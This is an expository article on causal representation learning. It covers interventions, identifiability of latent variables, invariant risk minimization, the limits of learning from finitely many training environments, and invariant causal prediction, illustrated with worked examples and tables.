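# Learning causal representations from a limited number of training environments

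## Latent causes, environments and invariance

Causal representation learning is a field of machine learning that tries to recover the unobserved causes behind raw data such as images or gene readings. A microscope picture of a cell is recorded as pixel values. The causes worth knowing are features of the cell and whatever an experimenter has done to it, because pixels don't cause one another in any useful sense. A gene-expression reading lists the activity of thousands of genes, many of which rise and fall together because they belong to the same biological process. *Towards Interpretable Deep Generative Models via Causal Representation Learning* (Moran and Aragam, 2025) uses genes and images as its two motivating cases. In both, the aim is to recover a small number of causes, and the causal links between them, from many measurements.

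The case for learning causal representations is that statistical patterns can fail when conditions change. The number of storks in a European country predicts its birth rate reasonably well, but adding storks would not raise the birth rate. Schölkopf, Locatello and colleagues (2021) use this example in *Towards Causal Representation Learning* to argue that a statistical model is reliable only while the experimental conditions stay the same, whereas a causal model should also predict what happens when someone changes them. To find causes, most methods compare data from several conditions. Much of the difficulty is that a theorem can assume data from every imaginable intervention, while a laboratory has only a handful of conditions and limited data from each.

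### Causal models and interventions

A structural causal model describes how each variable in a system gets its value. For variables V₁, …, Vₙ it consists of n assignments,

Vᵢ := fᵢ(PAᵢ, Uᵢ),

where PAᵢ stands for the direct causes of Vᵢ (its parents), fᵢ is a function, and Uᵢ is a noise term for everything the model leaves out. The noise terms are independent of one another. Drawing an arrow from each parent to its child gives the causal graph, which must contain no loops. The assignments hold more information than the probability distribution they produce. For two dependent variables A and B, the joint distribution equals P(A)P(B | A) and also P(B)P(A | B), so without further assumptions a single table of observations fits "A causes B" and "B causes A" equally well.

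An intervention replaces one or more assignments and leaves the rest unchanged. Moran and Aragam give a linear example in which z₁ influences z₂ and both influence z₃, by the rule z₃ = −3z₁ + 3z₂ + noise. An intervention that fixes z₂ deletes the arrow from z₁ to z₂. The rule for z₃ keeps its coefficients and is applied to the new value of z₂.

A hard intervention cuts a variable off from its causes. Schölkopf and colleagues reserve the term for setting a variable to a constant, while *Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning* (2026) includes any replacement by a fixed distribution that ignores the variable's parents, with the constant as a special case. The wider definition is more useful, since both kinds of replacement remove the arrows into the variable. A soft intervention changes how a variable depends on its causes without removing the dependence. In *Causal Representation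 Learning from General Environments under Nonparametric Mixing*, Ng, Xie and colleagues (2025) note that soft interventions are common in genomics, citing RNA interference and CRISPR-based gene activation. Both techniques shift a gene's activity while the cell's own regulation continues to act on it.

An environment is one condition under which data are collected, with its own probability distribution over the same variables. It need not come from a deliberate experiment. In *Invariance, Causality and Robustness*, Bühlmann (2018) gives the example of records from ten countries, where the observed environments are those ten countries and the environments of interest include all other countries. An intervention is unseen if it produced none of the training environments. It may be stronger than the interventions that did, act on a different variable, combine several targets or be of a different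 kind.

### Why one dataset cannot reveal the latent variables

In causal representation learning, the causal variables Z are latent, meaning that they are not measured directly and have to be inferred from the data X. The usual assumption is that X = g(Z), where the mixing function g is unknown but the same in every environment, and no two values of Z produce the same X. For photographs, g represents the optics and the camera.

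A quantity is identifiable if the data distributions and the assumptions together determine it uniquely, up to accepted ambiguities. Latent variables have no predefined names or units, so some ambiguity is unavoidable. In *Invariance & Causal Representation Learning*, Bing, Hochsprung and colleagues (2024) accept ambiguity in order and scale. They count an estimate Ẑ of the true latent variables Z as correct if Ẑ = DPZ, where the matrix P reorders the variables and the diagonal, invertible matrix D changes their units. For example, if the true latent variables are an object's width and brightness, a correct estimate can list brightness first and give the width in inches, but its first entry cannot be width plus brightness.

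A looser standard, element-wise identifiability, also allows a nonlinear change of scale within each variable, such as taking the logarithm of the width. *Multi-Domain Empirical Bayes for Linearly-Mixed Causal Representations* (2026) defines both standards and treats identifiability up to order and scale as the stronger. *What is causal about causal models and representations?* (2025) describes element-wise identifiability as the most one can hope for in the usual setting with interventions on latent variables.

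With an unrestricted mixing function, one dataset meets neither. The argument takes two lines. For any invertible map m,

X = g(Z) = (g ∘ m⁻¹)(m(Z)),

so the latent variables m(Z), with mixing function g ∘ m⁻¹, produce exactly the same data as Z with g.

Since m may blend all the latent variables together and the two versions agree on every data point, more data of the same sort cannot separate the variables. Requiring the latent variables to be statistically independent does not help either. *Independent mechanism analysis, a new concept?* (Gresele, von Kügelgen and colleagues, 2021) describes a counterexample. It transforms each independent variable to follow a standard Gaussian distribution, rotates the whole set, and then reverses the transformations. Independent standard Gaussian variables have the same joint distribution after any rotation, so the new variables have exactly the original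 distribution and are still independent. Yet each is now a blend of the old ones, unless the rotation only reordered them or flipped their signs.

Extra environments undermine the argument only if we assume something about how the environments differ, because otherwise one can apply the same m in all of them. In the set-up of Ng and colleagues, a rival model must reproduce the distribution of X in every environment with a single mixing function and a single causal graph, so all the differences between environments come from changed mechanisms. If we rotate two independent latent variables, for example, an intervention on one of the originals will typically change both rotated variables. Assuming that each environment alters only one variable then rules out the rotated version. How much a method can recover therefore depends on both the strength of such assumptions and the number of environments.

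### The invariance principle

One candidate for such an assumption is the invariance of causal mechanisms, which means that the distribution of an outcome Y given its direct causes does not change when somebody intervenes on other variables. Bing and colleagues credit the economist Trygve Haavelmo with first stating it formally in 1944.

Schölkopf and colleagues illustrate invariance with weather stations, where altitude A affects average temperature T. Austria and Switzerland have different distributions of altitude, so the joint distribution of A and T differs between them. But P(T | A) should be nearly the same in both, because it reflects the physics that makes high places cold. The reversed conditional P(A | T) isn't stable in this way, because it also depends on how much high ground each country has.

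The proof of the principle is trivial, as Bühlmann says. The distribution of Y given its parents depends only on the function f_Y and the noise, and by assumption the environment changes neither. The proof therefore depends on two conditions. The environment must not act on Y directly, and the noise in Y must be independent of Y's parents, which excludes an unmeasured common cause of Y and its parents. *Causal inference using invariant prediction* (2015) accordingly allows hard and soft interventions on every variable except Y.

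The model also assumes that mechanisms are separable, meaning that each equation stays the same under interventions on the other variables. *Causal Inference* (2025) calls this the autonomy assumption and cautions that real systems do not always satisfy it. For instance, a tax that raises a price may also change how buyers respond to any given price, in which case the old equation linking price to demand no longer holds.

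The principle is that causal relations are invariant across environments. Inferring that a relation is causal because it looks stable in the observed environments is much harder, and Bühlmann notes that it usually requires very many environments or specific further assumptions.

### A worked example with three variables

Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, give a small example that shows both the promise of the principle and its cost. X₁ causes Y, and Y causes X₂:

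X₁ := noise with variance σ²
Y := X₁ + noise with variance σ²
X₂ := Y + noise with variance 1

All the noise is Gaussian with mean zero. The two training environments have σ² = 10 and σ² = 20, and the task is to predict Y by least-squares regression. Regressing on X₁ alone gives a coefficient of 1 whatever σ² is. Regressing on X₂ alone gives σ²/(σ² + ½). Regressing on both gives coefficients of 1/(σ² + 1) on X₁ and σ²/(σ² + 1) on X₂.

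| Variables used to predict Y | Coefficients at σ² = 10 | Coefficients at σ² = 20 |
|---|---|---|
| X₁ alone | 1 | 1 |
| X₂ alone | 0.952 | 0.976 |
| X₁ and X₂ | 0.091 and 0.909 | 0.048 and 0.952 |

Only the regression on X₁ is the same in both environments, but it fits the training data by far the worst of the three. X₂ is Y plus noise of variance 1, so the regression on both variables has an average squared error of 0.91 in one environment and 0.95 in the other, compared with 10 and 20 for the regression on X₁ alone. Ordinary training on the pooled data, known as empirical risk minimization, therefore relies almost entirely on X₂. With equal amounts of data from the two environments, it gives coefficients of about 0.06 for X₁ and 0.94 for X₂.

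If an intervention now sets X₂ to one million, Y does not change, because X₂ is an effect of Y. Y will almost never be more than 20 from zero, but the pooled rule predicts a value near 940,000. The rule that uses X₁ alone is exactly as accurate as before. Since interventions can make X₂ arbitrarily large, this causal rule is the only predictor whose worst-case error stays finite. Arjovsky and colleagues use the example to motivate invariant risk minimization, a training method that seeks a representation on which one predictor is optimal in every training environment.

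In this example, the noise in Y changes between environments, so the mean of Y given X₁ is invariant but its full distribution is not. A procedure that demands identical prediction errors in every environment would reject X₁ along with everything else, which is why Arjovsky and colleagues require only a stable mean and a bounded variance. A useful criterion also has to require accuracy, because using no variables and always predicting zero is perfectly stable too.

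### Three limits of a training set

A training set can have too few environments, too few samples in each, or too narrow a range of values. Fixing one of these problems does not necessarily help with the others.

The σ² = 10 data alone cannot show that the coefficient of 0.952 on X₂ is unstable, and a million more rows from the same distribution would only make the estimate of that coefficient more precise. Randomly splitting the data and labelling the parts as separate environments does not help either. Arjovsky and colleagues observe that two random subsets of one large dataset follow the same distribution and so add no diversity. Additional environments help only if their distributions differ in ways relevant to the question.

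The number of samples matters because the differences between environments can be small. The coefficient on X₂ changes by only 0.023 between the two environments. With 100 samples from each, the standard error of that difference is about 0.026, so chance alone could easily produce it. The true coefficient on X₁ is constant, but its estimates will differ by around 0.14 through chance, so X₂ would look like the stable variable in a naive comparison. Roughly 500 samples per environment are needed for the change in the X₂ coefficient to reach twice its standard error.

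Even with many environments and unlimited data in each, the range of observed values limits what can be learned. The support of a variable is the set of values it takes with positive probability or density. If X₁ lies between −5 and 5 in every environment, the data determine its relation to Y only on that interval and not at, say, 50. The worked example extends the rule beyond the observed range by assuming linearity. Bing and colleagues stress that for nonlinear functions, learning from bounded support and predicting beyond it requires strong assumptions about which functions are possible. Many theorems avoid the issue by assuming full support, as Ng and colleagues do for the latent variables. Gaussian variables satisfy that assumption in theory, but a thousand draws with variance 10 will almost never include a value more than 15 from the mean.

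### Predicting well and recovering the latent variables

Research on invariance has two goals that are easily confused. The first is to predict Y well in new environments. Arjovsky and colleagues measure success by the largest average error in any environment under consideration, seen or unseen. The second is to recover the latent variables, up to order and scale, usually along with the causal graph connecting them.

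Bing and colleagues show how far apart the two are. Suppose the latent variables cause Y through a function f. A predictor that works from raw data must in effect undo the mixing and then apply f, which gives f(g⁻¹(X)). Now insert any invertible map Ψ together with its inverse:

f(g⁻¹(X)) = (f ∘ Ψ⁻¹)(Ψ(g⁻¹(X))).

The model makes the same predictions in every environment whether its latent variables are Z or Ψ(Z). So even data from all possible interventions, which single out one best predictor under the paper's assumptions, do not determine the latent variables.

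Suppose Y = Z₁ + Z₂ + noise, and a network has learned to represent the data by the sum Z₁ + Z₂ and the difference Z₁ − Z₂. The sum alone predicts Y as well as possible, so this representation is harmless for forecasting. But it is misleading for a biologist who wants to know which of the two processes, Z₁ or Z₂, to target. The difference looks irrelevant to Y even though Z₁ and Z₂ both cause Y, and an experiment that changed only one process would change both the sum and the difference.

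Recovering Z exactly does not guarantee good prediction either, because one must still find out which latent variables cause Y and what f does at values that no training environment reached. Bing and colleagues ask whether recovering every latent variable separately is the right goal for robust prediction, and suggest that weaker forms of identifiability may be enough. That seems right for forecasting, but working out what will happen if a drug shuts down one particular process requires having that process as a separate variable.

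## What could be learned from every possible intervention

If a laboratory could carry out every possible intervention on a system and repeat each one without limit, anything it still failed to learn would be impossible to learn with its method. Bing and colleagues analyse this ideal case for methods that rely on invariance. They prove that the laboratory could predict an outcome correctly under any intervention, but that correct prediction alone would not reveal the latent variables.

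In their set-up, d latent variables Z = (Z₁, …, Z_d) produce an outcome

Y := f(Z) + ε,

where f is the causal predictor and ε is noise with mean zero. The latent variables may also cause one another, through any functions with additive noise, and all the noise terms are independent. Y causes none of them. The laboratory records Y directly, but in place of Z it sees only X = g(Z), under the usual assumptions about the mixing function g. Each environment comes from a do-intervention, a hard intervention that sets some of the latent variables to constants, such as Z₁ := 3 and Z₂ := −1. No intervention acts on Y.

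### The worst-case prediction problem

Take first the easier case in which the laboratory can observe Z. Bing and colleagues judge a candidate predictor q by its average squared error in the worst environment and look for the q that makes this error smallest:

min_q sup_Q E_Q[(Y − q(Z))²].

Here "sup" is the supremum, or least upper bound, and Q ranges over every distribution we can get by setting all the latent variables to constants, however large.

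The linear version came first. Meinshausen (2018), in *Causality from a Distributional Robustness Point of View*, stated that for a linear model the causal coefficients are the only solution. The reason is short. If Y = βᵀZ + ε and a candidate uses coefficients b, then under the intervention Z := a its expected squared error is

Var(ε) + ((β − b)ᵀa)².

If b = β, the second term is zero for every a. For any other b, some a makes the term positive, and doubling that a quadruples it, so the worst-case error is infinite. With a single latent variable, a coefficient that is wrong by 0.01 adds 0.0001 to the squared error at a = 1, but 10,000 at a = 10,000.

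This characterises the causal predictor without providing a way to compute it. In Bühlmann's version of the linear result, the maximum is taken over all environments of interest, most of which nobody has observed. In *Invariant Models for Causal Transfer Learning*, Rojas-Carulla, Schölkopf and colleagues (2015) prove a related theorem for predictors that use an invariant set of variables. They show that such a predictor is optimal, but not that it is the only optimum. They also stress that the theorem assumes invariance in the new environment, which cannot be tested on the training data.

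Bing and colleagues extend Meinshausen's result to nonlinear f (their Lemma 1). Since Y = f(Z) + ε, the error of a candidate q splits into three parts:

E_Q[(Y − q(Z))²] = E_Q[(f(Z) − q(Z))²] + Var(ε) + 2E_Q[(f(Z) − q(Z))ε].

The intervention Z := a turns f(Z) − q(Z) into the constant f(a) − q(a). The third part is then a constant times the mean of ε, which is zero, and what remains is

E_Q[(Y − q(Z))²] = (f(a) − q(a))² + Var(ε).

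If q = f, the error equals Var(ε) under every intervention. Any other function q differs from f at some point a. The laboratory can carry out the intervention Z := a, under which the error of q exceeds Var(ε), so f is the only solution. The published proof states that the error of q exceeds Var(ε) under every intervention in the set. This is too strong, since q may agree with f almost everywhere, and the argument needs only one such intervention.

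The lemma also holds if we add interventions on only some of the latent variables, because adding environments cannot lower another predictor's worst-case error, and the error of f stays at Var(ε) in every environment.

Without linearity, though, a rival's worst-case error can be very close to that of f. Suppose f(z) = z, the noise has variance 1, and the rival is q(z) = z + 0.1 sin z. The rival's worst-case error is 1.01, compared with 1 for f. Even at z = π/2, where the two functions differ most, it takes about 400 repetitions for the difference in their predictions to reach twice the standard error of the average outcome. This matters in any real laboratory, because its samples are limited.

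### Adding the unknown mixing function

When the laboratory sees only X, it must choose both an estimated mixing function ĝ and a predictor q, and it predicts q(ĝ⁻¹(X)). Only the composed map h = q ∘ ĝ⁻¹ affects the error. Bing and colleagues prove that the best h is unique and equals f ∘ g⁻¹ on the image of g, the set of observations that some value of Z can produce (Lemma 2). The proof adds one step to the previous one. If h gives the wrong prediction at an observation b in the image, there is a value a with g(a) = b, and the intervention Z := a reveals the error.

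The restriction to the image is necessary because the laboratory can intervene on Z but not on X directly. For example, let Y = Z + ε with a single latent variable, and let X = (Z, Z²). Every observation then lies on a parabola. The maps h(x) = x₁ and h′(x) = x₁ + 5(x₂ − x₁²) agree everywhere on it, so no intervention on Z can distinguish them. At the point (1, 2), which is off the parabola, they predict 1 and 6. A new camera or a scratched lens could produce observations off the parabola, and even the complete set of interventions on Z does not determine what to predict for them.

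The two parts of h are not unique, because inserting an invertible map Ψ and its inverse between f and g⁻¹ changes no prediction (see the previous section). Bing and colleagues state this non-uniqueness as their Theorem 1 and call it unsurprising, because the unknown g adds a degree of freedom that nothing in the problem removes.

The theorem covers only what one can learn from prediction errors, and the data contain other information. If an intervention fixes Z₁ and leaves Z₂ free to vary, the observations trace out a curve along which only Z₂ changes. If a network represents the data by Z₁ + Z₂ and Z₁ − Z₂, both of its coordinates change along that curve, which suggests that neither is the variable the experimenter fixed. The worst-case problem does not use this information. Methods that compare the distributions of X across interventions can use it, but they require further assumptions.

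### Why a linear outcome does not help

A natural remedy is to restrict f. Suppose f is linear and the laboratory considers only linear predictors. Then a reparametrisation Ψ is acceptable only if f ∘ Ψ⁻¹ is also linear, and one might hope that this forces Ψ to be linear. If it did, the latent variables would be known up to a linear transformation, and several existing methods can start from there.

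Bing and colleagues show that the hope fails whenever there are two or more latent variables (Theorem 2). Let Y = Z₁ + ε, and let

Ψ(z₁, z₂) = (z₁, z₂³).

This map is invertible and nonlinear, but the predictor is linear both before and after the change because it returns only the first coordinate.

Cubing is a nonlinear change of scale within one variable, so (z₁, z₂³) fails the order-and-scale standard but still passes the element-wise one. The same reasoning allows the map (z₁, z₂) ↦ (z₁, z₂ + z₁³), which is likewise invertible and leaves the first coordinate unchanged. Its second coordinate mixes the two latent variables, so the resulting representation fails both standards.

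Nor does the problem depend on Y ignoring Z₂. For general coefficients, Bing and colleagues rotate the latent variables so that f depends on one coordinate only. With Y = Z₁ + Z₂ + ε, the rotated coordinates are the sum and the difference, apart from scale, so

(Z₁ + Z₂, (Z₁ − Z₂)³)

supports a linear predictor that is optimal under every intervention.

A single outcome constrains the representation in only one direction and leaves the other d − 1 free. Bing and colleagues suggest that it would take at least d outcomes to constrain all d directions. Suppose there are d outcomes with Y = ΘZ + noise, where Θ is an invertible d × d matrix. If a linear predictor B also works on the new representation u = Ψ(z), then ΘΨ⁻¹(u) = Bu, so Ψ⁻¹(u) = Θ⁻¹Bu and Ψ is linear. A study of five cellular processes would need at least five outcomes that respond to them in linearly independent ways. It would still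 recover only linear combinations of the processes. Earlier work that Bing and colleagues cite needed an extra sparsity condition to separate the individual variables.

### A finite list of interventions

Lemmas 1 and 2 rely on a supremum over infinitely many environments. A real laboratory has only finitely many environments, so the worst case becomes the largest error among them.

Suppose there is one latent variable, the true function is f(z) = z, and the laboratory sets the variable to −1, 0 and 1. The function q(z) = z³ also fits all three environments perfectly.

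| Value set by the intervention | True function z | Rival z³ | Excess squared error of the rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 (training) | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| 0 (training) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 (training) | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.5 (unseen) | 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.14 |
| 2 (unseen) | 2 | 8 | 36 |

The decomposition of the error still holds, and the noise term still vanishes, but the last step of the proof fails. That step picks a point where q and f differ and uses the intervention at that point. Such points exist, but none of them is on the list. More samples would not help, because both functions already match the average outcome at −1, 0 and 1.

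The excess squared error at z = 2 can exceed 36 by any amount. Every function z + c(z³ − z) fits the three environments, and its excess squared error there is 36c². The same construction works for any finite list a₁, …, a_k if we add c(z − a₁)⋯(z − a_k) to the true function. So if every function is a candidate, no finite number of such interventions is enough.

Restricting the candidate functions reduces the number of interventions needed. If only straight lines are possible, two different interventions determine the answer. In a linear model with d latent variables and no constant term, d interventions suffice when their vectors a are linearly independent, since β − b would have to be orthogonal to all of them and therefore zero. Smoothness is a weaker restriction and rules out less. If neither function can have a slope steeper than L, the two can differ by at most 2Lδ at a distance δ from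 a listed intervention where they agree. This bound is useful only near the listed interventions, so covering a region can take many of them. A grid from −1 to 1 in steps of 0.1 takes 21 interventions for one latent variable and more than four million for five.

When g is unknown, assuming that f is linear helps less than it seems to, because f ∘ g⁻¹ is generally nonlinear even if f is linear, as Bing and colleagues point out. For example, if f(z) = z and g(z) is the cube root of z, a predictor that uses X has to compute x³. Predicting the effect of interventions that push X outside its observed range therefore requires assumptions about f ∘ g⁻¹, and *A causal framework for distribution generalization* (Christiansen, Pfister and colleagues, 2020) shows that those assumptions must be strong.

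### What the interventions contribute

Training on a finite number of environments is different from training on finite support, though Bing and colleagues treat them as the same. When an intervention fixes every latent variable, X has the same value in every sample, so the environment reveals f at only one point. If the latent variables are free to vary, a single environment can cover a wide range of their values.

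In this set-up, one such environment is enough to learn the causal predictor wherever that environment has data. The noise ε is independent of Z and has mean zero, so the average of Y at Z = z is f(z). Each observation x corresponds to only one z, so the average of Y at X = x is f(g⁻¹(x)), which is the causal predictor. Ordinary regression estimates this average, so with enough data and a flexible enough family of functions, it recovers the causal predictor on the environment's support without an invariance condition.

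*Optimization-based Causal Estimation from Heterogenous Environments* (2021) proves the linear case with observed variables. If the regressors are true causes of Y and independent of its noise, and the matrix E[ZZᵀ] is positive definite, then the causal coefficients are the only least-squares solution. The matrix is positive definite only if the data span the latent space. Under the intervention Z := a, the matrix is aaᵀ, which has rank one, so a single intervention of this kind never satisfies the condition when there are two or more latent variables.

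The cubic example shows how much the spread of values matters. Suppose the laboratory makes no intervention at all, and Z follows a standard Gaussian distribution. The excess error of z³ is then

E[(Z³ − Z)²] = 15 − 6 + 1 = 10.

With noise of variance 1, z³ has an average squared error of 11, compared with 1 for the true function. Data from one environment without interventions can therefore easily rule out z³, even though unlimited samples from three interventions cannot.

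The infinite set of interventions in Lemma 1 therefore supplies coverage. In the three-variable example of the previous section, the second environment was instead needed to reveal that X₂, an effect of Y, was an environment-dependent feature. Bing and colleagues exclude such features by assuming that Y has no effects among the latent variables. Rothenhäusler, Meinshausen and colleagues observe in *Anchor regression* (2019) that, in general, the causal coefficients may predict the training data much worse than least squares does, but in this set-up they predict it equally well.

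Lemma 1 doesn't need the assumption. Bing, Wahl and colleagues (2023) remark in an earlier version of the paper that ε is independent of the latent variables whenever an intervention sets all of them. This would hold even if Y normally influenced some of them, because the intervention cuts those arrows. The independence would then come from the interventions, much as it comes from randomisation in a trial.

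The assumption is often unrealistic for images. Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen (2017), in *Conditional Variance Penalties and Domain Shift Robustness*, note that the object's class usually causes the image. They trained a network to detect whether people were wearing glasses, using photographs in which image quality was lower for people with glasses. Its error was about 2% on similar photographs and more than 65% when they reversed the relation between glasses and quality. More photographs from the first environment would not have corrected the mistake, because low quality predicted glasses there.

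### Stronger assumptions or a weaker goal

Bing and colleagues conclude that the invariance assumption does not match the goal of element-wise recovery, and that researchers should reconsider one or the other.

Bing and colleagues propose assuming that the mixing function is linear. If g and its estimate are both linear, Ψ must be too, which rules out cubes but still allows sums and differences. Existing methods can separate linear blends under further conditions, but they concede that the proofs for these methods don't require robust prediction. They suspect that adding invariance would do no harm, but they don't see how it would help. The regression argument gives a reason to share their doubt, because in their set-up every invertible representation already has a predictor that is optimal in all environments, so requiring one rules out none of these representations.

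The alternative is to accept a weaker form of identifiability. Bing and colleagues point to work in which knowing the latent variables up to an affine transformation, meaning a linear blend plus a shift, was enough to predict the effects of interventions beyond the training support. They also mention partial disentanglement, which separates some latent variables and leaves others blended, and forms of invariance that hold only near the training data. Bühlmann goes further, proposing to define a model as causal if its predictions are invariant. Under that definition, the sum and difference of two causes are as good a causal representation as the causes themselves.

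*Unifying Causal Representation Learning with the Invariance Principle* (2024) gives a positive result for one such weaker goal. It applies invariance directly to the latent variables, assuming that some group of them shares a property across datasets. If the representation also keeps enough information, one can recover each invariant group as a block, without separating the variables inside it. The latent variables that change between datasets are generally not identifiable unless they are independent of the invariant ones and the learned map from data to representation is invertible. This is awkward for someone planning experiments, because the variables that an intervention changes are often the ones they most want to identify.

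## Finding the causes of an outcome when the candidate variables are observed

Much of the difficulty in the previous section came from the unknown mixing function. Now suppose the laboratory measures the candidate causes X₁, …, X_p directly in each environment, together with the outcome Y. It then only has to decide which candidates are parents of Y, without learning a representation. This is still not trivial because some candidates may be effects of Y, like X₂ in the earlier three-variable example.

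### Invariant causal prediction

The standard method, invariant causal prediction (ICP), comes from *Causal inference using invariant prediction*. Call a set of candidates invariant if the distribution of Y given those candidates is the same in every environment. If no environment changes the mechanism of Y, the parents of Y form an invariant set. ICP searches for such sets in two steps:

1. For every subset of the candidates, including the empty set, test at level α whether it is invariant.
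2. Output the variables that belong to every accepted subset.

In the linear case, a simple version of the test fits one regression to the pooled data and checks whether the residuals have the same mean and variance in each environment.

For example, let X₂ := X₁ + noise and Y := X₁ + X₂ + noise, where both noise terms have variance 1. The variance of X₁ is 1 in one environment and 3 in the other. With unlimited data, regressing Y on each subset gives the following results.

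| Subset | Coefficients in the two environments | Residual variance in the two environments | Invariant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | none | 6 and 14 | No |
| X₁ | 2 and 2 | 2 and 2 | Yes |
| X₂ | 1.5 and 1.75 | 1.5 and 1.75 | No |
| X₁ and X₂ | (1, 1) and (1, 1) | 1 and 1 | Yes |

ICP accepts {X₁} and {X₁, X₂}, so it outputs X₁. This is correct but incomplete, since X₂ is a parent too.

ICP's output contains no false causes with probability at least 1 − α. The output is the intersection of all accepted sets, so it contains only parents whenever the test accepts the true parent set. A valid test at level 0.05 rejects that set at most 5% of the time, so the output is free of false causes at least 95% of the time. ICP may run thousands of tests, but it needs no correction for multiple testing, because the output can include a false cause only if the test rejects the true parent set. Wrongly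 accepting another set can only remove variables from the output.

In simulations of 100 scenarios, *Causal inference using invariant prediction* found that ICP kept its rate of false selections to the intended 5%, while all six competing methods reached rates of 40% or more. ICP was best at recovering the exact parent set in 23 scenarios, compared with 54 for LiNGAM, a method designed for non-Gaussian noise.

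### Why the output may be empty

With only one environment, there is nothing to compare, so the empty set counts as invariant and the output is empty. With unlimited data, adding environments never shrinks the output, but it may still be empty.

Mogensen, Thams and Peters (2022), in *Invariant Ancestry Search*, give an example in which the environments act on X₁ and X₂, both of these cause X₃, and X₃ is the only parent of Y. The set {X₃} is invariant because it contains Y's only parent. The set {X₁, X₂} is also invariant, because X₃ responds to X₁ and X₂ in the same way in every environment. The two sets have no variable in common, so ICP returns the empty set, even with unlimited data.

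Mogensen and colleagues also derive exactly which parents ICP finds when data are unlimited. Write E for the environment, CH(E) for the variables that it acts on directly, PA for parents and AN(Y) for the ancestors of Y, meaning its direct and indirect causes. Then the output is

PA(Y) ∩ [CH(E) ∪ PA(AN(Y) ∩ CH(E))].

So ICP finds a parent of Y only if the environments act on that parent directly, or if it is also a parent of another ancestor of Y that they act on. The formula assumes faithfulness, which means no dependence in the graph disappears through an exact numerical coincidence. In the example above, the environments act only on X₁, which has no parents, so the formula gives {X₁}.

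Mogensen and colleagues propose a less strict method that can report more variables. They call an invariant set minimal if it has no smaller invariant set inside it, and they report every variable that belongs to a minimal invariant set. All these variables are ancestors of Y, though not necessarily parents. In their example, the method returns X₁, X₂ and X₃. Its guarantee is weaker than ICP's because it holds only in the limit of large samples and requires a test that detects violations of invariance, whereas ICP's holds even if the test misses most violations.

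### Exactly which sets are invariant

Patel (2026), in *What Environment Invariance Identifies*, describes the whole family of invariant sets. Under three assumptions, a set S is invariant if and only if

PA(Y) ⊆ S and S contains no descendant of Y,

where the descendants of Y are its direct and indirect effects. Adding non-descendants to the parents does no harm, because they carry no further information about Y once the parents are known. With ten candidates, of which two are parents of Y and three are descendants, the other five may each be in or out, which gives 32 invariant sets. Invariance alone therefore does not single out the parents, but they are the smallest invariant set and also the intersection of all of them.

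One of the three assumptions is the usual one that no environment changes the mechanism of Y. The other two concern how the environments differ, and Patel states them separately because either can fail while the other holds.

Descendant activation requires that for every set containing a descendant of Y, at least two environments give different distributions of Y given that set. For example, it fails if Y has an effect D and no environment changes how D depends on Y or on anything else. The parents together with D then form an invariant set. A method that picks the most predictive invariant set will include D, and the resulting predictor may fail badly when an unseen intervention acts on D. ICP avoids this problem because it returns the intersection of all invariant sets. If the other condition holds, every invariant set still contains all the parents, so the intersection is still PA(Y).

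Parent activation requires a similar difference for every set that lacks at least one parent. When it fails, some set lacking a parent is invariant, and ICP drops the parents missing from that set. Patel simulated this with 1,000 candidates and four parents, scoring the overlap between output and parents from 0 to 1. The average score was 0.41 when every intervention environment disturbed every parent, 0.15 when each parent was disturbed in only one environment, and 0.03 when no environment disturbed any parent. Each average covers only eight runs, but the method failed as expected, returning almost nothing rather than false causes.

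Changing the distribution of every parent is not enough, because the change in a parent must also be one that other candidates cannot explain. Patel suggests that it is sufficient for some environment to shift each parent's distribution given the other parents, provided that the shift does not cancel out before it reaches Y. An example from Mogensen and colleagues shows that this condition is too weak. In their example, the distribution of X₃, the only parent, changes and the change reaches Y, yet {X₁, X₂} is still invariant.

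### Testing invariance on real samples

ICP's guarantee depends on a valid test, which is hard to build when the relation between Y and its parents may be nonlinear. Patel compared several test designs on simulated data with ten candidate variables and five environments. Patel applied each one to the true parent set, so every rejection was an error. The target error rate was 0.05.

One design fits a single regression to all the data, groups the samples by their predicted value of Y, and compares the residuals across environments within each group. Its error rate was 0.493 when the true relation was linear. Samples with the same predicted value can have very different values of X, so the environments remain unbalanced within a group, and the test wrongly registers this imbalance as a change in the mechanism. The other design, the generalised covariance measure, predicts both Y and the environment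 label from X and tests whether the prediction errors are correlated. It rejected the true parents every time (an error rate of 1.000) because strong interventions had pushed the environments so far apart that X almost determined the label, and the method fails in that case. ICP's guarantee would therefore hold with a probability of only about one half with the first design, and ICP would have no guarantee with the second.

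The design Patel adopted uses a more flexible regression and groups samples by X itself. Its error rates were between 0.060 and 0.087, still slightly too high. When an effect of Y was added to the true parents, it detected the addition only 28% of the time, compared with 86% for the same regression without grouping. Large differences between environments make violations of invariance easier to detect, but they also leave fewer values of X that occur in more than one environment, and the comparison can use only those values.

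Small samples also make the test accept too many subsets. In the simulations with 1,000 candidates, Patel first narrowed these to ten, which have 210 subsets of size four. With a sample size of 500, the test accepted 25 of these subsets on average, and with 2,000 it accepted four. When the test wrongly accepts so many subsets, the intersection of the accepted subsets is usually empty. At a sample size of 1,000, the output also contained an average of 0.38 false causes per run, which Patel attributes to runs in which the test rejected the true parents.

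### The computational cost of the search

Even with perfect tests, trying every subset quickly becomes impractical, because twenty candidates have about a million subsets and forty have about a trillion. *Causal inference using invariant prediction* suggests shortening the search by assuming a maximum number of parents or by first discarding candidates that do not help predict Y in the pooled data.

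No shortcut is likely to work in every case. Gu, Fang and colleagues (2025) prove in *Fundamental Computational Limits in Pursuing Invariant Causal Prediction and Invariance-Guided Regularization* that the search is NP-hard even for linear regression with two environments. A polynomial-time algorithm for it would give one for every problem whose solutions are quick to check, so P would equal NP, which most computer scientists doubt. The task is to decide, from the exact covariances in both environments, whether any subset of the variables has the same nonzero regression coefficients in both. More samples would not help, because the covariances are already exact. Computation is therefore a separate limit from the number of environments, the number of samples and the range of values.

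The proof translates 3SAT, a standard hard problem, into a search for invariant sets. A 3SAT problem asks whether some assignment of true and false to the variables satisfies every clause in a list, where a clause looks like "v₁ or v₂ or not v₃". Seven of the eight possible true/false patterns for a clause's variables satisfy it. Gu and colleagues create one candidate variable for each satisfying pattern of each clause, plus one extra, so k clauses become 7k + 1 candidates. In one environment the candidates are uncorrelated, and every regression coefficient equals 1 for any subset of them. They choose the correlations in the other environment so that the coefficients are again all 1 only if the subset contains the extra variable and exactly one pattern per clause, with no two patterns contradicting each other. Each invariant set then corresponds to one solution of the 3SAT problem.

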